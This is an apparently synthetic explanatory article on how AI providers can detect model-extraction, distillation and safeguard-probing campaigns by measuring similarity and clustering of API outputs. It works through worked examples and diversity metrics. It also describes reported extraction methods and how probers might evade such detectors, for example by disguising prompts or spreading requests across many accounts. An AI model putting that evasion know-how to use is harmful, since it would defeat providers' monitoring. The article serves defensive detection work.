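# Detecting automated probing of an AI API from the similarity and clustering of its outputs

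## What automated probing is and why outputs can reveal it

Automated probing means using a program to send an AI model large numbers of requests in order to learn about the model or copy it, rather than to use the answers themselves. The requests usually go through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software exchange messages with a model running on the provider's machines. The customer's account has a payment method and a secret key, which is sent with each request. A request contains a prompt, which is the text or image the customer supplies. The model returns an output, such as an essay, code, a one-word label or a score.

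An API keeps the model's internal numbers (its weights) out of the customer's hands, but that protects less than one might expect. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out how an outsider can copy a model from prompts and outputs alone. The outsider sends N prompts to the target model M, stores each output M(xᵢ), and then trains a second model M′ to match them:

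$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here H is the set of models the outsider could train, and L measures how far the copy's answer lies from the original's. Nothing in the formula refers to the inside of M. What the outsider does need is a good number of outputs, and every one of them leaves from the provider's own servers, where the provider can look at it. (Newer methods get by with fewer requests, as Zhao and colleagues also note, which leaves less to look at.)

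To look, the provider gathers a batch of requests into a window, from one account or from many pooled together. It then asks whether the outputs in that window resemble those in its baseline traffic, meaning past requests that it believes to be ordinary. For that it needs to express resemblance as a number. Comparing letters is easy but misses paraphrase, so a provider can instead run each output through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding: a list of numbers, often several hundred, that places texts of similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

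$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. For example, suppose an encoder gives only two numbers per text. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" becomes (4, 3), "The package should reach you Tuesday" becomes (3, 4), and "Whisk the eggs before adding flour" becomes (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25. The two delivery notices have a similarity of (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96, though the only word they share is "Tuesday". The first delivery notice and the egg instruction have a similarity of (4×(−3) + 3×4)/25 = 0.

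### Three kinds of probing

**Distillation** is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described it as simply prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data elsewhere. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that produces the data the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The technique is legitimate in itself. AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own large models, and some licences allow outsiders to do the same. Even a joint warning from three US security agencies in September 2026 called it legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reserves the word "adversarial"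 for malicious copying, which often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms.

A distiller who wants particular skills sends many prompts that exercise them. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding over long tasks, and interpreting images and diagrams among the usual targets. The reasoning steps that lead to an answer are especially valuable, so a distiller may ask for them in every request and store the prompt, reasoning and answer together as one training example.

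No single request in a probing campaign has to look odd. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of copying the company's Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges in total. Anthropic printed an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst with statistical rigour and deep domain knowledge, and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business student might send that. It was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. The repeated wording around the changing content is a template, and the evidence in this case is in the prompts. The example shows what a campaign looks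 like, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often honest customers produce a similar set of requests.

There is better evidence that a provider can learn little from a single prompt. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried a text-anomaly detector called DATE on individual extraction prompts (prompts meant for copying a model). It scored 49.5 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect separation. A test that compared windows of 1,500 prompts with baseline traffic flagged every window made up entirely of extraction prompts and 0.3% of ordinary windows. Liu and colleagues tested only prompts, not outputs.

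**The search for an input that fools a classifier** produces a different pattern, a long run of nearly equal inputs. A classifier is a model that returns a label, such as "dog" or "spam". An adversarial example is an input x′ that differs very slightly from an ordinary input x but gets a different label. Someone with the model's weights can calculate which slight change will work, while someone who sees only labels has to find it by trial and error. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) explains why the inputs in this search are so similar. Each round changes the image only a little, and because one label carries so little information, the attacker must also try points scattered around the current image to work out which direction helps. Chen and colleagues built a detector based on this similarity and found that it easily caught the leading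 search methods of the time.

They measured the images that attackers sent, though, and the outputs of such attacks carry little information. In one of the searches they describe, the attacker starts with an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original picture in small steps, checking that the wrong label remains. The outputs would then be that label repeated, with a different one wherever a step went too far. An ordinary user sorting six hundred photographs of his dog gets much the same outputs. An attacker can also build the fooling input offline, on a substitute model, which leaves no run of queries to detect.

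**Tests of where a model refuses** are the remaining kind. Persistent bad actors continuously test a model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The tester generally sends variants of one request and notes which ones the model declines, so the window fills with refusals. Refusals tend to be short and similar, so the outputs may cluster tightly even when the tester has worked hard to make the prompts look unrelated. But a nurse whose reasonable question about overdoses is refused will also rephrase it several times, and safety researchers run such tests as part of their work.

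### Why the pattern should survive in the outputs

The argument for examining outputs is strongest for distillation, because the distiller needs the outputs as training data. Prompt templates are easy to reword. A program can change the role in the prompt from expert analyst to helpful consultant, shuffle the sentences or translate them, and the answers will be about as useful for training as before. The answers are harder to disguise, because a distiller who wants ten thousand worked analyses with the reasoning written out has to get the API to return them.

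The closest published evidence of such a trade-off concerns prompts rather than outputs. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who chose extraction prompts that were more like ordinary traffic. In windows where these made up 5% of requests, the detection rate (the share of windows containing probing that the detector flags) fell from 84% to 70% with one selection method. The student model's accuracy also fell, from about 76% to 67%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered one small task, classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and the attacker selected different prompts instead of paraphrasing the good ones.

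Outputs also have drawbacks. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different texts. All customers of one model also receive answers in that model's habitual style, such as its usual openings and list layouts, which makes unrelated outputs more similar. When the output is only a label, most of the information is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues mention that a working system could add information about responses to their detector. Experiments support the claim that probing is visible in prompts, but the claim that it is visible in outputs so far rests more on the argument that similar prompts get similar answers.

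### Repetition, clustering and coverage

Outputs can be "too similar" in several senses, and a provider that confuses these senses will measure the wrong one. For example, an account might receive 1,000 outputs in a day.

Repetition means that the same text appears again, as when 400 of the outputs read "No defects found". Near-duplicates, which differ only slightly in wording, also count. A provider can find most repetition by comparing strings of characters, without embeddings.

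Clustering means that the outputs fall into a few dense groups, with the outputs in each group more similar to each other than to the rest. A thousand different solutions to calculus problems may form one tight cluster without repeating a single sentence. Five hundred unrelated answers, each returned twice, contain many duplicates but no large group. A provider that only counts duplicates would flag the unrelated answers and miss the calculus solutions.

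Coverage is how evenly the outputs spread over the possible subjects. People's requests to a model are usually uneven. A lawyer's account produces mostly contracts and an occasional recipe, and even the pooled outputs of a thousand customers concentrate on whatever is popular that week. A program that collects one answer on each of 1,000 topics produces a much more even spread, which is anomalous even though the outputs don't repeat and hardly cluster.

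Probing can show up as too little or too much variety in the outputs, depending partly on what the prober wants. Zhao and colleagues distinguish targeted extraction, which goes after a narrow skill, from general extraction, which uses broad, diverse inputs to copy the model's overall behaviour. Targeted extraction should produce tightly clustered outputs, while general extraction should spread them out. The pattern also depends on the scale at which the outputs are compared. If someone copies a model's medical knowledge, the outputs form a single cluster among all possible subjects, but within medicine they may range from dermatology to toxicology more evenly than any patient's or doctor's questions would.

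Liu and colleagues found, when measuring prompts, that extraction can move a detector's score in either direction. They adapted several older detectors, including SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar requests, and CAP, which computes a coverage score. They ran each detector once with a rule that raised an alarm only when the score deviated in one direction, and once with a rule that covered both directions. On windows made up entirely of extraction prompts, the two-directional rule raised the share flagged from 64.3% to 100% for SEAT and from 28.6% to 100% for CAP. The experiment used fourteen pairings of extraction prompts with ordinary ones. Since 64.3% is nine fourteenths and 28.6% is four fourteenths, the one-directional rules probably flagged every such window in some pairings and none in the others. The two-directional rule also increased the false-positive rate, which is the share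 of ordinary windows flagged, from 7.0% to 13.0% for SEAT and from 6.6% to 12.6% for CAP.

Whether outputs can reveal an unusual spread of inputs depends on their length. A paragraph has a subject, so a provider can map many such outputs by subject and check whether their spread is unusual. A classifier with two labels returns only those labels however varied its inputs are, so its outputs can't reveal excessive variety.

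### Ordinary automation repeats itself too

Many honest customers also automate their requests, and their outputs can resemble those of probing. A retailer that has a model label 200,000 customer reviews overnight as positive, negative or mixed gets back only three distinct outputs. Engineers who test software built on the model send the same few dozen prompts after every change to their code. A publisher that wants one practice question for each entry in an encyclopedia will get outputs spread evenly across many topics, as would someone copying the model wholesale.

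Some benign uses closely resemble probing. Anthropic reports that one of the laboratories it accused had Claude grade answers against a rubric to train another model on the grades. Researchers also commonly use language models to grade other models' answers, but only to evaluate them. The Frontier Model Forum says that every method it lists also has benign uses, and that this makes detection a significant technical challenge. Similar outputs are evidence that a program is sending the prompts, and sometimes of what it is collecting, but they do not prove probing. Two distillers can send the same prompts and receive the same answers when only one of them has a contract that allows it.

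## Choosing what to compare: prompts, outputs, accounts and windows

A provider sees every prompt and output, so it can measure similarity among the prompts, the outputs, or both. The two measures often differ. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| Prompts | Outputs | Example | Measure that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Varied | A program sends "Act as an expert analyst and explain this table step by step" 5,000 times, each time with a different table: rainfall, rents, football scores. | Prompt similarity |
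| Varied | Similar | A program asks 300 times how vaccines produce immunity, once inside a letter to an aunt, once inside a pub quiz, once in Portuguese, and always wants two plain paragraphs in English. | Output similarity |
| Similar | Similar | A program sends "Write a metaphor about time" 1,000 times. | Both |
| Varied | Varied | A program asks one question about each of 10,000 encyclopedia entries, or a reseller passes on whatever its own customers ask. | Neither |

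The table-explaining program is recognizable by its prompt template, much like the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic saw in many variations. Its outputs are similar in style, but they are about rainfall, rents and football, so a provider that compared only outputs could easily miss them.

In the vaccine example, comparing the outputs reveals the shared question that the prompts hide. Rewording the question isn't enough to hide it, because an encoder will still place "How do vaccines work?" close to "By what mechanism does vaccination protect people?" To move the prompts apart in an embedding, the prober has to place the question in different contexts, such as the letter and the quiz.

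Repeated sampling of one prompt is easy to spot without looking at the outputs, because a program can count identical prompts. A distiller might sample repeatedly to collect several solutions to one problem and keep the best, while an engineer might do it to check that an application behaves consistently.

When prompts and outputs are both varied, neither measure detects the traffic. The encyclopedia program may still stand out because its coverage is unnaturally even, but resold traffic lacks that pattern because real people wrote the requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as though its own model, Kimi, had written them. WDEZ reports the same allegation against DeepSeek and contrasts the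 practice with bulk querying. If the allegations are right, the text of those exchanges was ordinary customer traffic, and a provider would have to find the campaign through the accounts involved.

### Judging outputs against their prompts

Output similarity means little until the provider knows how similar the prompts were. It can build this into the score. For two requests i and j, let s(pᵢ, pⱼ) be the similarity of their prompts and s(oᵢ, oⱼ) the similarity of their outputs. From baseline traffic the provider works out m(x), the average output similarity among pairs of requests whose prompt similarity is about x. The excess for the pair is then

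$$e_{ij} = s(o_i, o_j) - m\big(s(p_i, p_j)\big)$$

Suppose baseline pairs with a prompt similarity of 0.9 have an average output similarity of 0.7, and pairs with a prompt similarity of 0.2 average 0.15. A shop that sends nearly the same prompt all day, with prompts at 0.9 and outputs at 0.72, has an unremarkable excess of 0.02 over the baseline. The disguised vaccine questions, with prompts at 0.2 and outputs at 0.75, have an excess of 0.60. The table-explaining program might have prompts at 0.9 and outputs at 0.3, for an excess of −0.40. A large negative excess can therefore indicate a template with changing content.

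An account with an excess near zero may still be probing the API. The thousand metaphors about time would score near zero, because identical prompts normally produce similar answers, and so would the encyclopedia questions. The provider therefore also has to check prompt similarity separately. Comparing outputs helps most when someone has disguised the prompts. This method is a proposal and hasn't been tested as a detector. The closest experiments, by Liu and colleagues, used only the text of the prompts.

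Sometimes an output is best compared with a model's earlier reasoning rather than with other outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which the company withholds from customers. In one method, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt and transcribe it. A provider that keeps the original reasoning could check new outputs against it. Some overlap is normal within a single conversation, since a model may draft parts of its answer while reasoning, but a long word-for-word match with reasoning from a separate conversation would be hard to explain innocently.

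### How alike the answers are to begin with

The function m(x) matters most where prompts are nearly identical, because ordinary answers are already very similar there. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, and sampled 50 answers to each from each of 25 language models. For each model and request, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection.

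Different models also answered alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Paraphrased requests also led to word-for-word overlaps, which matters for a provider because its customers rarely type identical prompts. Two unconnected customers who each ask for a phone case slogan can receive near-duplicates.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the main figure but disputed its meaning. When fifteen more recent models wrote metaphors on twelve subjects, answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805. They object to the comparison with random pairs because any competent writer's answers to one prompt would share a topic, a language and roughly a length. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same prompt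 that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In Jiang and colleagues' data, those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

How a provider should read a similarity score of 0.8 depends on whether the answers came from the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that only about one in 2,000 pairs of answers to unrelated prompts exceeds 0.8, so a provider that calibrated on random pairs would think this threshold was very strict. Among pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt, between 20% and 32% exceed it, depending on how one decides which ideas count as different. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so some of the homogeneity remains even in this fairer comparison. Whether it reflects a failure of imagination in the models is unsettled, because neither study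 has a usable set of human answers to compare with. A provider doesn't need to settle this, because honest customers with similar prompts will get similar answers either way.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) found a somewhat weaker version of the effect in a harder task. Twelve models from four companies each read scientific papers and proposed new hypotheses to extend them, ten times per paper. Answers from different companies' models had a similarity of 0.64 on one set of papers and 0.69 on another, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for repeated answers from a single model. The request evidently accounts for much more of the similarity than the choice of model.

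A model's habitual style adds little to the similarity between its answers when they cover different subjects. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of 0.111 between one model's answers to different prompts, and 0.109 between different models' answers to different prompts. This comparison would not detect a style common to all the models, but both figures are so low that such a style can't be adding much. The effect of style among answers on the same subject is unknown.

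A prober can also spread the outputs by asking for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of a single model's answers, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings spread, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. The number of distinct ideas, as counted by another AI model, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance. One added sentence may therefore lower measured similarity without giving the prober many more ideas. A distiller who needs correct solutions to equations has less room to vary the outputs this way than one who is collecting metaphors.

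### Preparing the text

Before embedding the outputs, a provider should remove or set apart anything that makes them similar for reasons unrelated to probing. The reasons for most of these steps come from how embeddings and language models work, not from published tests on API traffic.

Refusals need the most care, because a few dozen stock replies can dominate a window's similarity score. Suppose 40 of an account's 100 outputs are refusals with a similarity of 0.95 to one another, while every other pair scores 0.11. Pairs of refusals make up 780 of the 4,950 possible pairs, enough to raise the average similarity from 0.11 to 0.24, even though the 60 real answers still average 0.11 among themselves. The provider should take refusals out of the similarity score and report their share separately, together with the similarity of the prompts that led to them. Forty refusals on forty subjects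 suggest a badly designed application or an overcautious model, whereas forty on one subject suggest a test of the model's limits or a legitimate user, such as a nurse, who keeps asking about it.

Some refusals are hard to find. If a separate safety filter blocked the request, the provider's log will record it. But the model itself may decline one part of a request and help with the rest, or give general advice that never answers the question. A rule that looks for "I can't help with that" at the start of the response would miss both.

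**Fixed formats and stock phrases** cause a milder version of the same problem. Many applications ask for JSON, a machine-readable text format that stores data in named fields. The outputs {"product": "kettle", "verdict": "faulty"} and {"product": "lamp", "verdict": "fine"} differ only in their values, so the provider can drop the field names and compare the values. It can also remove polite openings and closing offers of further help. The provider can identify these phrases more safely by looking for sentences that recur across many unrelated accounts in baseline traffic, because removing whatever recurs within the account under examination would delete the repetition it is trying to detect. The format is still useful as a label, since an account whose outputs all have the headings "Reasoning" and "Answer" may be collecting training examples.

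**Temperature** controls how randomly the model chooses words, and customers can often set it. Near zero, the same prompt produces almost the same text each time. Raising it eliminates exact duplicates sooner than it eliminates similarity. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0, twice their usual value, together with min-p, a rule that discards words far less likely than the likeliest one. Fewer answers were nearly identical, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Because min-p restrains some of the randomness that a high temperature adds, the test doesn't show the effect of temperature alone. It is practical to store the temperature with each output and compare outputs generated at similar temperatures.

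**Cached answers** are stored copies that a service returns when the same prompt arrives again, without running the model. They match exactly at any temperature. The provider should mark them and exclude them from the similarity score but still count the requests, because a prober's repeated question is informative even when the answer is cached. A cache on the customer's side hides repetition, since the repeated requests never reach the provider.

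**Length** can make outputs hard to compare when they are very short or very long. A three-word output gives an encoder little information, so a provider is better off counting repeated short answers than embedding them. A single embedding of a 3,000-word report blurs its subjects together, and many encoders process only the first few hundred words. Splitting long answers into passages helps, but each output should carry the same total weight however many passages it has, or a few long reports will dominate the comparison. The provider should also leave out pairs of passages from the same answer, which naturally resemble each other. Between these extremes, length may matter less, since *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports only a modest correlation between average output length and similarity across models.

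Providers should label each output with its language and task type. A French contract summary is best compared with other French contract summaries, because outputs that share a language and genre are more similar even when nobody has copied anything. But comparing outputs only within each language would miss the same question sent in twelve languages, so a provider also needs to compare across languages, using an encoder that places translations close together.

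### One account, one organisation or everyone

The same outputs can look suspicious or ordinary depending on whose requests share a window. A window for one account is the simplest to act on, because the provider knows whom to ask or suspend. It works when a prober sends many requests through each account. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts, according to WDEZ. That is about 850 per account if they shared the load evenly, so a window of 1,500 requests would fill in under two days. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, according to The Next Web. At fewer than six requests a day per account, the same window would take about nine months to fill. In the reasoning-extraction campaign, The Tribune reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users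 in two days, or about four each, which is too few for any similarity measure to do much with.

Grouping accounts by organisation catches a company that divides its work among several keys or employees. But the provider has to know who the customer is, and fraudulent accounts are designed to prevent that. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that, according to a joint warning from US security agencies, the accused companies also go through several cloud providers and through aggregators, which resell access to many models and automatically jumble user information. All of an aggregator's customers may then appear as one organisation, which makes a distiller among them as hard to find as in general traffic.

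Pooling everyone's requests removes the need to know who sent each one, but it dilutes the probing. In tests on prompts, Liu and colleagues' detector flagged 59.0% of windows in which extraction made up 5% of the requests, and 93.7% when it made up 10%. The share can be far smaller in real campaigns. If a provider handled 100 million requests during the two days in which OpenAI saw those 16,000 requests, a random window of 1,500 would contain at least one of the 16,000 about a fifth of the time. Dilution can also happen inside a single account. Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

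A provider can avoid some of this by pooling only requests that already have something in common. OpenAI did something like this when it started from one extraction pattern and found related prompt patterns across more than 15,000 users. At four outputs per user, a group that size would contain tens of thousands of outputs. However, requests grouped by similar prompts will also have similar outputs, so that similarity is evidence only if it exceeds what such prompts normally produce.

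### By count or by clock

A window also needs an end. It can close after a fixed number of requests or after a fixed time.

Windows that hold the same number of outputs are easier to compare, because a score based on 1,500 outputs is much steadier than one based on twenty. Liu and colleagues used this kind and found that larger windows were far better at exposing diluted extraction. The weakness is delay, since a prober who sends six requests a day may never fill a window that a busy customer fills in a morning. A window that does fill may combine a burst of probing with months of harmless use.

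Clock windows produce a score every hour or day and line up the activity of accounts that act together. That suits a campaign like the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, in which traffic was synchronised across accounts. Daily windows would also show surges like the one in the extraction that OpenAI reported, which began at low volume on 1 July and rose sharply later in the month. But the number of outputs in each window varies, so a quiet account's score can jump from day to day even when its behaviour hasn't changed, and the provider needs a separate baseline for each window size. Daily rhythms also affect the scores. A publisher's overnight batch looks alarming compared with its daytime chat, even if it is normal compared with the previous night's batch.

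A workable compromise is to close each window at 1,500 requests or after a week, whichever comes first, and to overlap consecutive windows so that a burst isn't split between them. If an account still has too few outputs after a week, the provider can carry its requests into a longer window or pool them with similar requests from other accounts. Both options take more storage and require keeping customers' text for longer, which the provider's privacy commitments may not allow.

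## Measuring how similar a set of outputs is

Cosine similarity compares two outputs, but a window of 1,500 outputs contains more than 1.1 million pairs, so a provider has to reduce these comparisons to a few numbers. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, usually to check whether training data or a model's writing is varied enough, and the same formulas work on prompts and outputs. They tested these measures on news summaries, essays and encyclopedia sentences rather than API traffic, so the results show how each measure responds to repetition and variety, but not how many probers a provider would catch with it.

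### Counting repeated wording

The simplest measure is the share of exact duplicates. A program normalises each text, for example by putting it in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, and then counts the number u of different texts among the n outputs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{u}{n}$$

If 400 of 1,000 outputs read "No defects found" and the others are all different, the number of distinct texts, u, is 601 and the duplicate share, D, is 0.399. Counting distinct texts takes one pass through the data, because the program can store a short fingerprint of each text instead of comparing texts in pairs. Exact matching finds repeated labels, cached replies and stock refusals, but it misses texts that differ by even one word. For example, "No defects found in unit 4117" counts as a new text for every unit because the number changes. Replacing numbers with a placeholder would fix this, but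 "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 95" would then count as duplicates.

Jaccard overlap tolerates small changes. A program lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text. It then divides the number of runs found in both texts by the number found in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, "The refund will reach your account within five days" contains seven three-word runs. Changing "five" to "ten" leaves five of them intact, so the two texts share five of nine distinct runs, an overlap of 0.56. With single words the overlap would be 0.80. "Expect your money back inside a week" shares no three-word run with either text, so its overlap is 0 although the message is much the same. Overlap is also low when the texts differ greatly in length. A 50-word reply copied whole into a 500-word report produces an overlap of only about 0.1.

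A provider can score a whole set of outputs by averaging the overlap over all pairs. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) does this for stories using single words, then repeats the calculation with pairs of grammatical categories to find repeated sentence structures.

Distinct-n pools the outputs and asks how many of their word sequences are different:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

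Later work credits this measure to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to stop chat systems from answering "I don't know" regardless of the input. A thousand copies of that reply contain 3,000 words but only three different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.001. The measure ignores which output a sequence came from, so one report that repeats itself lowers the score in the same way as many outputs that share a phrase.

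Self-BLEU keeps the outputs separate. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in a group of reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a set of tools for evaluating generated text, scores each text in a set V with all the others as references and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\, V \setminus \{x_i\}\big)$$

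A high Self-BLEU score means that the texts reuse each other's wording. The score depends heavily on the length of the word sequences being compared. One model in *Texygen* scored 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with up to five. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that Self-BLEU is also slow, because doubling the number of outputs quadruples the work.

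A much faster option is to compress the text. File compressors replace a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the outputs into one file and compress it with gzip, a common compression program:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the joined text}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

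A higher compression ratio means more repetition, whatever the length of the repeated passages. One can also replace each word with its part of speech and compress the result. "Rainfall fell sharply in March" and "Rent rose steadily in Leeds" both become the sequence noun, verb, adverb, preposition, name. This version suits the table-explaining program from the previous section, whose outputs shared a form but not a subject.

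Gzip can match repeated text only within a window of about 32,000 characters, or roughly ten outputs of 500 words. It will catch a phrase that recurs in every output, but it will miss a report repeated an hour later if more text than that came in between. A compressor with a larger window avoids this.

Measures based on words mistake paraphrase for variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example with two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. The sentences in one set differ in meaning, including one where the couple leaves the dog behind. The sentences in the other set all describe the same regular walk in different word orders. Self-BLEU, reversed so that a higher score means more variety, wrongly rated the paraphrases as more varied, at 0.593 against 0.486. A version of the Vendi score based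 on embeddings ranked the sets correctly, with 1.92 for the paraphrases and 2.69 for the varied set.

### Measuring similarity of meaning

The most common embedding measure is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A provider can calculate this without comparing any pairs. It first scales each embedding to length 1, so that the cosine of two embeddings is simply their dot product. It then adds all the embeddings together to get a vector S. The squared length of S is the sum of every embedding's dot product with every embedding, including itself. The n products of an embedding with itself each equal 1, and the remaining n(n−1) products average s̄, so

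$$\|S\|^2 = n + n(n-1)\,\bar{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{s} = \frac{\|S\|^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

We can check this with the two delivery notices and the egg instruction from the first section. Scaled to length 1, their embeddings are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.8, 2.2). The squared length of that sum is 5.48, so the mean similarity is (5.48 − 3)/6 = 0.41. The similarities of the three pairs are 0.96, 0 and 0.28, which also average 0.41.

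With the shortcut, this measure takes very little computation to maintain. A provider can keep one running sum per account, add each new output to it, and combine accounts by adding their sums.

Similarity to the nearest neighbour concerns each output's closest match instead of its average relation to the rest:

$$N = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses the distance 1 − N, where N is nearest-neighbour similarity, to measure local redundancy, meaning near-repeats within a set that may be varied overall. N can't be calculated from a sum of the vectors, so outputs have to be compared with each other, though fast search methods avoid most of the comparisons. N can also be the same for a few large groups as for many small ones. For example, five hundred unrelated answers, each returned twice, have a nearest-neighbour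 similarity of 1, and so do a thousand copies of one answer.

The Vendi score estimates how many different outputs a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. They put the similarities of all pairs into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, divide it by n and calculate its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue indicates how much of the set lies along one of n independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

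$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 when all n outputs are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. It is n when the outputs are completely unrelated, because each eigenvalue is then 1/n. Ten equally large groups of identical outputs, with no similarity between groups, score 10.

Finding the eigenvalues of a large table is slow, but Friedman and Dieng show that if each embedding has d numbers, a d × d table gives the same result. With 1,500 outputs and embeddings of 384 numbers, the table has 384 rows instead of 1,500.

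### How a mean can hide clusters

The table shows how these measures differ on three sets of four outputs. The first row is for four versions of one refund notice, and the second is for answers to four different questions. The third is for two refund notices and two soup recipes, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between a notice and a recipe.

| Set | Mean pairwise similarity | Nearest neighbour | Vendi score |
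|---|---|---|---|
| Four refund notices, all pairs at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.42 |
| Four different subjects, all pairs at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 3.79 |
| Two notices and two recipes | 0.37 | 0.9 | 2.43 |

For the notices and recipes, two of the six pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.1, so the mean similarity is (1.8 + 0.4)/6 = 0.37. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.525, 0.425, 0.025 and 0.025. The two large ones reflect the two subjects, and the two small ones reflect slight differences between texts on the same subject. The entropy of the eigenvalues is 0.886, and exp(0.886) is 2.43.

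Every output in the set of notices and recipes has a near-copy, although the mean similarity of 0.37 suggests a moderately varied set. Four outputs with a similarity of 0.37 for every pair would have the same mean but no near-copies, and their Vendi score would be 3.37. A provider needs at least two of the measures, because the mean alone would not distinguish these two sets. Nearest-neighbour similarity alone would not be enough either, since it is 0.9 for both the four notices and the set of notices and recipes.

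Friedman and Dieng observe that the mean similarity becomes less informative as the number of groups grows. With k equally large groups of identical outputs and nothing in common between groups, the mean is about 1/k. Going from 50 groups to 100 doubles the Vendi score but lowers the mean only from 0.02 to 0.01, which a provider could easily mistake for noise.

Real text shows a similar pattern. In their paper on *emb-diversity*, a free software tool for such measurements, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 lines of news, then added scientific abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text in turn, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. The mean similarity fell from 0.188 to 0.083 with the first addition but only from 0.059 to 0.048 with the last. The Vendi score rose with each addition, from 90 to 138, 179 and then 203.

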